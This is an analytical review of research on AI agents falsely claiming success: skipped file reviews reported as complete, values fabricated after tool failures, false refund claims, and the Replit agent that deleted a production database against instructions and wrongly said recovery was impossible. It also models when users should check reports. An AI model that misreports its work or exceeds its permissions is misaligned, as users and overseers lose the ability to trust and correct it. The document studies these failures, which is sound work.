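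A review's results are a poor guide to whether the agent overclaimed. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that had opened every file (32.4%). The false reports still listed many real defects, which would have made them look credible. A user who later finds a missed defect can't conclude that the agent skipped files, since agents that opened everything missed nearly a third. Across the complete and falsely complete reviews, those with a false claim contained 54% of the planted defects and 68% of the missed ones, so finding a missed defect should make a user only somewhat more suspicious.

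### When a tool fails without an error message

Agents also make false claims after a tool fails to return what they need. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) by asking a model for facts that it could get only from a company's internal systems, such as the balance of a particular account. The model had to query the system, which always returned something unusable. In the main test, an older model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered dishonestly 14.10% of the time. In all but one of these cases, it gave a value that the system's reply did not support. In the other, it declined to answer but gave a false reason.

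How often the model answered dishonestly depended mostly on whether the system announced the failure. The model never did so when the system returned an error, but did 45.3% of the time when the system returned a status of "ok" with the requested value blacked out. Most of these false reports therefore came from cases where the model had to infer the failure.

Sethi and colleagues then instructed the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 of 688 (0.87%). The instruction was less effective with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, where it reduced the rate from 28.29% to 6.09%. None of the nine frameworks they examined had instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

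Users would notice that some of these answers are false. For example, the study counts a reported balance of "#Zx!!" as a fabrication, and any customer would question that corrupted value. But an invented balance of $4,182.30 looks just like a real one. Users also can't rely on a warning, because only one of 5,111 responses gave a value and cautioned that it might be unreliable.

### Claims that the customer can check

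False claims may be less common where the customer can check them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving eight families of models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. They ended 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail conversations by falsely claiming success. In one example, an agent said it had refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database had no record of a refund.

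In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim of success. The simulated customer in those tasks could check whether the phone was working again and tell the agent if it wasn't, whereas an airline customer can't see the refund database. False claims may therefore be most common where users are least able to catch them. But telecom was the only domain where customers could check the result themselves, so other features of its tasks could explain the difference, and Advani calls for tests in more settings.

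A user could ask another language model to check the agent's work, but the same wording may mislead that model too. Advani gave five models transcripts of these conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from true ones, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A much simpler program, trained to recognize patterns of words in the transcripts, scored 0.83. The five models are now fairly old, and newer ones may do better. A program can also check a claim like "I read all 40 files" against the log, as OverclaimBench does, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the report sounds.

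### What developers catch

Developers sometimes notice when a coding agent falsely claims success. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes it found, the agent had misreported its own work. Typically, the agent claimed that a feature worked or that an upload had succeeded, and the developer contradicted it in the next message. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became less frequent per message, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

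Developers mostly responded by telling the agent to fix the problem. Only 1,504 episodes, of all kinds, had a resolution visible to Tang and colleagues in the conversation. In 91.5% of these the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. The last figure probably understates how often agents admit failures, because the search relied on complaints and would miss a failure that an agent admitted before anyone objected. Tang and colleagues also cite an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of about 6,000 sessions, in which users pushed back against an agent's output in 41% of turns. Developers clearly do object to some of what agents produce, but objecting to code that doesn't run doesn't show that they check reports that seem fine.

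None of these figures estimates d, because the search could find only false claims that a developer had challenged. It would miss false claims that developers believed and, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, problems that developers silently worked around. A researcher could get closer to d by using the agents' logs to find every false claim in a set of sessions, then counting how many the user challenged. The Transluce study took the first step, using some of the same public sessions as Tang and colleagues.

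The false claims that users catch tend to be ones that their own experience soon contradicts. In one session from the Transluce study, an agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions. Its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers, but the agent recorded about a dozen decisions as the user's own. The user, who knew that nobody had asked the questions, was "really confused" and asked where the answers had come from. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the developer only had to restart the server to find out that the database tables were missing. But skipping the billing folder causes no error message, and if a security flaw is found there a year later, the user may never connect it with the agent's report.

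### Five conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do when they learn about an assistant's errors and when they don't. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They got about half right. They then discussed five questions with an assistant and answered those five again.

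The researchers had instructed the assistant, a language model, to argue for a particular answer in each conversation. In the first four, it was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer. The main measure was how many participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
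|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. Those whose assistant had never been right were less likely to follow it, but 61% still did. They had felt unsure about the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

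The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. The assistant's record then made no difference. It changed the minds of 89% of students after giving four wrong answers in a row, compared with 90% after four right ones.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not, which ruled out that the earlier results came from recruiting different people at different times. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so following the assistant meant giving up an answer they were sure of. With feedback, 67% followed the assistant that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had never been right. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. So without feedback, a bad record didn't make the assistant detectably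 less persuasive, but the result doesn't show that it made the assistant more persuasive.

The assistant was wrong on the last question in this experiment, so the 67% of these students who followed it gave up a correct answer, probably because it had just been right four times. Feedback made people rely more on an assistant with a good record and less on one with a bad record. That is sensible on average, but it made them more likely to accept the good assistant's one error.

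The third experiment also tested whether conversation was necessary. About half of the students saw only a one-line message giving the assistant's answer. Fewer of them switched, but the pattern was similar, with 25% and 6% switching with feedback and 19% and 16% without. People seem to have been learning whether the assistant's answers were reliable, and conversation made every answer more persuasive.

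In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited through an online service received advice from either a language model or another participant, and everyone saw the correct answers. A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers, perhaps because the humans often explained correct answers badly. On the first question, before the adviser had any record, the AI changed people's minds in 83% of disagreements and the humans in 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and that people lose it only when they see evidence of errors. This would mean that new users of an agent tend to trust its success reports from the start.

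### Doubting a claim without doubting the assistant

Participants who received no feedback often used their own knowledge to reject false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant changed their minds in 81% of disagreements when it was right but only 48% when it was wrong. Yet rejecting false claims didn't make them warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

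On this evidence, a user who suspects an overclaim may need confirmation from another source, such as the log, before the suspicion changes how much she relies on the agent. For example, she may find it odd that an agent reported reading 40 files in two minutes, and decide to check the billing folder herself, without thinking any less of the agent's other reports.

Even when users confirm that a claim was false, the effect is limited. Students in the first experiment who had seen the assistant fail four times rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them followed it on the next question. They also thought it about as likely that someone had instructed the assistant to mislead them as that it had made a mistake, so they learned that its claims were false but not why.

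The experiments have no condition in which the assistant admits an error. In 4% of all conversations with an AI, the assistant abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend. In 14 of these, it corrected a participant who already agreed with its wrong answer, which comes close to admitting a failure. But these concessions were not randomly assigned, and they clustered on a few questions whose wrong answers were hard to defend, so they can't show how an admission affects later trust.

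The experiments compare reliance after errors that people don't know about with reliance after errors that someone else exposes, which are roughly S and D in the earlier formula. They don't measure A. That would require a group whose assistant says after each wrong answer, "The answer I gave you was wrong." If people treated that message like the feedback on the screen, their reliance would fall about as far, and the admission would protect them from bad advice but wouldn't preserve their trust. If their reliance fell less, admitting the error would preserve some of the trust that is lost when someone else exposes it.

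The setting also differs from agent work in ways that could matter. The assistant gave advice rather than reporting on its own actions, and all five conversations took place in one session. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had less reason to check than a developer with a release at stake would.

### The Replit database

A well-known incident from July 2025 shows how unevenly one user can discover false claims. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. According to Gizmodo, he began posting about the project on July 11 and compared the agent favorably with an addictive video game. By the fourth day it was overwriting the app on its own. Lemkin caught false reports but kept using the agent. Tom's Hardware reports that he complained of lies and made-up data but still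 seemed positive about Replit at the end of day 8.

On day 9, a Replit user discovered that the coding agent had deleted his company's live database. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). When he confronted the agent, it confirmed the deletion and called it "a catastrophic error in judgment". This does not count as an admitted failure in this report, because he already knew about the deletion.

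According to a post by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduces, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he added. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The false statement made the situation look worse than it was, so it wasn't an overclaim. It is more consistent with an agent that had inaccurate information than with one that always makes its results look better, although the data it made up supports the second explanation. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

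Lemkin wrote that he would "never trust @Replit again" when he thought the data was gone, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The loss and the agent's disobedience were reason enough for anger, so the remark is little evidence of how much the false reports reduced his trust. It also doesn't establish whether he stopped relying on Replit, and news coverage from those days can't show that either. A few days earlier, he had kept using the agent after catching it in what he called lies.

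Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. According to Fortune, he also announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, but none of them checks whether its reports are true.

### Where overclaiming goes unpunished

The view that admitting failure protects trust therefore applies when users find out about the failure, either because someone tells them or because it becomes obvious. When the failure is hidden and users rarely check, an agent that overclaims can keep their trust, while one that admits the same failure loses some. In the adviser experiment by Sah and colleagues, overclaiming would have lost its advantage once users caught about half of the false claims. The evidence on coding agents does not suggest that users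 catch anywhere near half of the claims about unread files.

Even a user who seldom checks an agent's reports will probably catch it eventually if it overclaims constantly. Suppose she checks one in ten reports, chosen at random, against the log. If 55% of the reports are misleading, as they were across all the OverclaimBench runs, she has a 67% chance of catching at least one in 20 tasks. If only 1.8% are misleading, her chance is below 4%. An agent that rarely overclaims may therefore never be caught, and a long run of apparently good reports gives her less reason to keep checking. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how reliable she thinks the reports are.

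People who train models can also miss false success claims. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders reward convincing reports without seeing what the agent did, training will favor claims of completion over admissions of failure. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. A grader that compared each report with the agent's log would detect the unread files. A user would also notice them if the screen showed "25 of 40 files opened" beside the agent's claim to have read them all.

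## What a success report is worth from an honest and an overclaiming system

Checking an agent's work takes time, so a user who accepts most success reports without checking may be acting sensibly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes operators as complacent when they monitor a system less often than a normative rate and failures result. Judging whether users of AI agents check too little requires a similar standard, and a simple model can provide one.

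### When a check pays

Three probabilities describe the system:

- p = the chance that it succeeds at a task
- o = the chance that it claims success after a failure
- f = the chance that it wrongly reports failure after a success

The system can succeed and report it, which happens with probability p(1 − f), or fail and claim success anyway, which happens with probability (1 − p)o. The share of its success reports that are true is therefore

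P(success | success report) = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)o).

Two hypothetical systems each succeed at 80% of tasks and never report failure when they have succeeded, so p = 0.8 and f = 0. One overclaims after 10% of its failures and the other after 80%, which is about the share of misleading reports that Smyth and colleagues found among incomplete file reviews.

| Per 100 tasks | Overclaims after 80% of failures | Overclaims after 10% of failures |
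|---|---|---|
| True success reports | 80 | 80 |
| False success reports | 16 | 2 |
| Admitted failures | 4 | 18 |
| Share of success reports that are true | 83.3% | 97.6% |

Before reading any report, the user knows that a task has an 80% chance of success. A success report from the first system raises that chance only to 83%, so she learns little from it.

Suppose she loses 60 more minutes to a failure she misses than to one she learns of at once, and a complete check takes 5 minutes. If she accepts a success report unchecked, she loses an average of 10 minutes with the first system and about 1.5 with the second, so she should check every success report from the first and none from the second. Checking saves time on average when more than 5/60, or 8.3%, of success reports are false. With these figures, that happens when a system overclaims after more than about 36% of its failures.

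Over 100 tasks, checking the first system's 96 success reports takes her 480 minutes. If she accepts the second system's 82 success reports unchecked, she loses 120 minutes on average to the two failures she misses. The two systems do equally good work, but the second saves her six hours because it admits most of its failures.

The difference in honesty between the two systems changes her decision only when a missed failure would waste between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours of her time. If it would waste only 20 minutes, she shouldn't check either system, and if it would waste ten hours, she should check both.

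### Needless admissions

A system can also report failures that didn't happen. Suppose the second system still overclaims after 10% of its failures but also wrongly reports failure after 20% of its successes (f = 0.2). In 100 tasks it reports 34 failures, but only 18 of them (about 53%) are real. Its success reports are true 97.0% of the time, almost as often as before.

The user should still act on every failure report, because ignoring one would lose her 32 minutes on average, while a check takes 5. Even if the system reported failure after every success, 18% of its failure reports would be true, so she would lose an average of 11 minutes by ignoring one. The 16 needless admissions per 100 tasks therefore take her 80 minutes to check, or longer if she redoes the work without looking at it first. Since a missed failure loses her twelve times as much time as a check takes, a more cautious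 system saves her time as long as it adds fewer than twelve needless admissions for each overclaim it prevents.

That calculation assumes she keeps responding. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains why operators of alarm systems often don't. Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low so the system misses as few dangerous events as possible. Most alarms are then false, and operators may trust the system less, react more slowly and respond to fewer alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf phenomenon. A developer who trained an agent to report failure at the slightest doubt might get the same result.

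### What one report tells the user about the system

Users seldom know how often a system overclaims, so they have to infer it. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that her system overclaims after 10% of its failures or after 80%. For short, call the first type honest, whatever the cause of its errors. It admits 90% of its failures, while the overclaiming type admits 20%. If the system fails and admits it, the chance that it is honest rises from 50% to

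0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%.

If she instead discovers an overclaim, the chance falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 11%.

A success report that she doesn't check lowers her estimate of the chance that the system is honest only slightly, to 46%, because an honest system reports success on 82% of tasks and an overclaiming one on 96%. Ten such reports in a row would lower it to 17% if she knows that the system succeeds 80% of the time, because an honest system would probably have admitted a failure by then. A user who doesn't know the success rate may instead conclude that the system is very good.

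The failure is the same evidence about the system's ability whether the system admits it or she discovers it. Suppose she is also unsure whether the system succeeds at 70% or 90% of tasks, again with even odds. Either way she learns of it, one failure lowers her expected success rate from 80% to 75%. But an admitted failure and a discovered one have very different effects on her belief in the next success report.

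| What she learns from one task | Chance that the system is honest | Expected success rate | Chance that the next success report is true | Expected loss from not checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 80% | 90% | 6.1 minutes |
| Success report, unchecked | 46% | 81% | 90% | 6.3 minutes |
| Success report, checked and true | 50% | 81% | 91% | 5.6 minutes |
| Admitted failure | 82% | 75% | 93% | 4.2 minutes |
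| Discovered overclaim | 11% | 75% | 81% | 11.6 minutes |

After an admitted failure, she should expect more failures than she did before but trust the system's success reports more. In this example she can stop checking them, since the expected loss has dropped below 5 minutes. Her trust rises only because she initially doubted the system's honesty. If she had been 95% sure it was honest, she would have learned little about its honesty from the admission, and her belief in the next success report would have fallen from 96.7% to 96.5%.

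The table gives a reason to think that admissions protect trust, even if nobody sees the machine as a liar. An agent that miscounts its files because of a bug will probably miscount them again, so a discovered overclaim is a reason to doubt its next report even if nobody intended it. The table also shows how two researchers could get opposite results from the same users. An admission would lower trust if the researcher asked how often the system will succeed, but raise it if the researcher asked whether users would believe the next success report.

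### Compliance and reliance

Alarm researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. An admitted failure is like an alarm sounding, and a success report is like the alarm staying silent, which implies that nothing is wrong. Overclaiming success is then like a missed alarm, and admitting a failure that didn't happen is like a false alarm.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on without precautions while it is silent. With a coding agent, a user complies when she rereads the files it reports skipping, and relies when she accepts its claim to have read all 40. (Meyer's "reliance" is narrower than the usual sense, because it covers only the response to silence.)

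A rational user's compliance depends on what share of alarms are true, and her reliance depends on how often silence means that all is well. In the example above, needless admissions cut the accuracy of failure reports to 53% but hardly affected the accuracy of success reports, so they should have weakened her compliance and left her reliance almost unchanged.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials the gauge left its safe range, and students had to press a key as soon as they noticed. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms never missed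 a failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect and showed them after each trial whether their response had been right.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond to a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
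| Seconds to respond when the alarm correctly sounded | | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Skill at telling failures from safe readings (0 is guessing) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False alarms harmed students' performance on the gauge more than misses did. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm detected failures more slowly and less accurately than students with no alarm. They also steered worse than students with a perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they had no need to watch the gauge during silence, but they seem to have watched it anyway. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance, since students with the miss-prone alarm responded to true alarms as quickly as those with the perfect one.

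Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable and annoying than misses, so people may come to see the whole system as error-prone. They also suggest that frequent alarms are distracting, or that students looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster. Looking early would be fairly sensible when nearly half of the alarms are false.

Students accepted the alarm's silence in only 5% of the trials in which it missed a failure, because they had been warned that it missed most failures and could read the gauge themselves. The misses therefore did little damage, but this doesn't show that overclaims are less harmful than needless admissions. Users of an agent typically get no such warning and no feedback after each task. If people react most strongly to the errors they notice, needless admissions will lower their trust while most overclaims go unnoticed.

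Later studies disagree about whether false alarms also affect reliance. Each group in the original study had only seven or eight students. With 88 participants, Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found that false alarms affected only compliance and misses only reliance, much as the model predicts. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias...*, tried to replicate an earlier finding that false alarms discourage people more than misses do, using a simulated baggage check. People found targets faster with a miss-prone aid, but speed and accuracy did not generally differ between the two kinds of error. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a simulator study in which false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the warnings were less affected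 when the system missed something.

Misses can also discourage users more than false alarms do. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a simulated chemical plant in which Gérard and Manzey varied the accuracy of both alarms and silence. The share of alarms that people obeyed without checking fell by roughly 25% when alarm accuracy dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell by as much when the accuracy of silence dropped only from 98% to 93%. Schuler's own meta-analysis of 22 articles found that people followed alarms and silence more as each became more accurate, and the difference between the two trends could be due to chance. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that false alarms are worse.

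The severity of each error also depends on its consequences. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a miss on a railway can kill someone, while a false alarm may only delay the train. It also cites an experiment on fault detection in which an AI sometimes missed a fault and highlighted an undamaged area instead. This did more harm than a separate miss and a separate false alarm combined. An agent could make the same double error by reporting that it skipped the test folder when it had skipped the billing folder.

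### Do people check when they should?

Schuler worked out when checking is worthwhile in much the same way as above, then compared 125 students with that standard. The students steered a simulated drone while an automated aid reported whether a threat was present in four images. The aid announced when there was no threat, so its all-clear is closer to a success report than an alarm's silence is. Students could check the images themselves, but only by looking away from the steering display. A correct answer about the threat earned at most 5 points, and students lost about 4 steering points on average when they checked.

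Given how much looking hurt their performance, students should have accepted every all-clear, which was right 75% to 96% of the time, depending on the group. But the five groups checked between 50% and 81% of all-clears in the first 25 trials and, even with practice, still checked between 31% and 66% in the last 25. The standard of never checking is approximate, because Schuler estimated that effect from trials in which students had chosen to look, and they may have been steering differently in those trials anyway.

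These students received feedback after every trial and knew that a check would give them the right answer. People can evidently be too cautious when errors are visible and checking is easy, even if they lose points as a result. This is consistent with the evidence that people accept false claims when they get no feedback.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats each task as a success or a failure, but much real work is partly finished. Yang and colleagues classified 110 of the false claims they collected, about a third, as overstating how complete the work was. In one session, an agent had to add a drop-down list of domains to a web page. It changed one form and the server code, then reported "All changes are in place". But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used plain text boxes. A single label for the whole task would leave out either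 the finished work or the missing part, so it is better to apply the formula to each claim in a report separately.

A long report then takes longer to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a user must check before she can trust the rest. Suppose half of all reports are entirely true and the other half each contain two false claims. She must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, for a report that passes the check to have at least an 80% chance of being entirely true. For a 90% chance, she must check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. A check that takes 5 minutes for a short report could take most of an hour for a long one.

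Few checks catch everything. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checks that catch only some errors, and the worker must redo the task whenever she catches one. A 5-minute check that catches fewer than half of the failures isn't worth doing, even with the system that overclaims after 80% of them, because it saves less than 5 of the 10 minutes she expects to lose.

The harm from a missed failure also depends on when the user finds it, because an early error can spoil every later step of a long task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses when an agent should stop during a task and ask the user to confirm its work. The 48 people who tested it finished tasks 13.5% faster than when they confirmed only at the end, and 81% preferred the checks during the task. By the same logic, an agent saves the user more time by admitting a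 failure when it happens than by waiting until the final report.

The model also assumes that reports come from a single system with a fixed rate of overclaiming, but many agents now hand parts of a task to subagents. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Suppose five subagents each report success, and each report has a 97.6% chance of being true. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 88%. The user's expected loss from not checking is then about 7 minutes, so she should check the combined report even though no single subagent's report would be worth checking on its own.

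The rate of false success claims probably varies by task. The customer-service agents that Advani studied made far fewer of them in the one domain where the customer could test the result. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a user who judges an agent's honesty by the claims she can easily check will overestimate its honesty on the others. Published measurements could help, and Anthropic already scores its Claude 5 models on false claims of completion. But a user would need figures for tasks like her own, including those where she can't easily check the result.

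## Do admissions improve reliance or only change how much people trust?

An agent's admission that it skipped the billing folder shouldn't make the user doubt the rest of its review. But she may become wary of everything the agent did, or be so reassured by its candor that she checks nothing.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three early experiments in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was there. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had been told why it might err. This explanation raised both trust and reliance. According to *Perfection Not Required?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2021), it did so even when the aid didn't deserve it. The 2021 paper also cites a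 similar finding by Ehrlich and co-workers that people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation if it came with a good reason.

Knowing why an aid generally errs doesn't show a user which cases it got wrong. In *AI Apology*, a review of research on apologies by AI systems, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) distinguish an apology's emotional and social effects from the information it carries. Users can use that information to see what went wrong and adjust their trust. An apology that only soothes them may restore their trust without giving them a basis for adjusting it.

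### Moving trust up or down

A user can rely on a system as often as it is right, yet rely on it in the wrong cases. Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 tasks right, and a user accepts 70% of its right outputs and 70% of its wrong ones. She accepts 70 outputs in all, which looks like perfect calibration. But she makes the right decision on only 58 tasks (she accepts 49 right outputs and rejects 9 wrong ones), fewer than the 70 she would have got by accepting every output.

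Now suppose that a share p of the outputs are right, and an admission makes her less likely to accept any output, right or wrong, by k percentage points. Her share of right decisions then changes by

(1 − 2p) × k.

If a system is right 70% of the time, a general loss of trust that lowers a user's acceptance of right and wrong outputs alike by 10 percentage points leaves her with 4 fewer right decisions per 100 tasks. If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, this loss of trust helps her only when the system is wrong more than half the time. When the system is right more than half the time, an admission helps her only if it lowers her acceptance of wrong outputs by more than it lowers her acceptance of right ones.

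*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured how reliance changes with trust. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned the right one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

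In the study, when doctors' first answers differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. An admission that only lowered their trust would therefore probably reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance.

This evidence is correlational, and doctors who reported low trust may already have been more skeptical. But the doctors' general feeling about the AI still seems to have affected how they treated its next answer, even though they learned the right answer after every problem and so had far more information for judging the AI than most users of an agent have.

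### Disclaimers and stated limits

The least specific admission is a standing disclaimer that a system may make mistakes. If the same sentence appears under every answer, it can't help the user tell good answers from bad ones.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, ran an exploratory survey of disclaimers. In it, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, which had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and the disclaimer's position had no statistically significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. They rated the influence of a bold disclaimer at 3.40 out of 5, but they also gave a rating of 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured influence very well.

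In open comments, some participants took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest or aware of its limits, and one said this increased their confidence in the information. Todkar's subtitle says that disclaimers "create overconfidence", but the evidence for that comes from these comments. The study doesn't report whether people trusted the AI paragraphs more with a disclaimer than without one. It also didn't vary whether the paragraphs were correct, so it couldn't have detected better or worse calibration.

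A developer can be more specific by naming a known weakness in advance. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their skin lesion experiment by introducing the program differently to five groups. One group saw no examples of its predictions, and others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

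The group that received this warning trusted individual predictions about 6 points out of 100 more than the group that saw no examples. Most of the increase probably didn't come from the warning, because people who saw the same two kinds of example without it were already about 4 points above the group with no examples. The remaining 2 points could be due to chance. Explaining more about the program seems to have raised trust a little, whether or not the explanation was flattering.

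Ventura and colleagues also measured how far each person's trust was from the program's actual performance. On three of the six performance measures they used, this distance differed significantly between the group with the warning and the group with no examples. The set of 15 cases that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the distance, compared with 3% for the introductions. The researchers infer that people noticed how good the predictions were. But the distance is usually calculated using the program's performance on those cases, so it would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same trust ratings. The sets explained only 6% of the variation in trust itself.

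Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since the researchers didn't tell them the correct diagnoses. The warning was little help, because knowing that blurring can cause errors doesn't show a layperson which of the 15 predictions it affected. Users are in much the same position when a coding agent's developer warns that the agent "sometimes skips files in large projects".

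### Doubts about a single answer

Language models can also express doubt about a particular answer, and the wording can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of trivia answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". These figures show that people respond to expressions of doubt, but they don't show whether people benefit from doing so.

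In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether admitting uncertainty improves reliance. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. The AI got four questions right and four wrong. For some participants, a randomly chosen half of its answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

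| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI by 6 points and increased people's accuracy by 9. The AI was right exactly half the time, so by the formula above, accuracy would not have changed if people had lost trust equally in right and wrong answers. They must have become more selective. But they can't have used the hedges to identify the wrong answers, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to include one.

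The most likely explanation is that the hedges led people to look for other evidence. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the hedged questions and 23% of the unhedged ones, and one wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google." Their accuracy was about the same on hedged and unhedged questions (75.7% and 73.6%), which suggests that they became more careful with all of the AI's answers. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, though, because differences between the groups in their use of sources were not statistically significant.

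The extra care was worthwhile partly because the AI was so inaccurate. People who never saw its answers did better than any group that did. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, most of the extra searches would only have confirmed its answers. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, a drawback for the developer, though they didn't change how trustworthy people thought it was.

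More detailed displays of doubt don't necessarily lead to more checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment comparing displays of uncertainty about individual tokens (words or parts of words), about the relations stated in an answer, and about the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that they became better at detecting errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. They may have seen the display as a substitute for checking the answer themselves.

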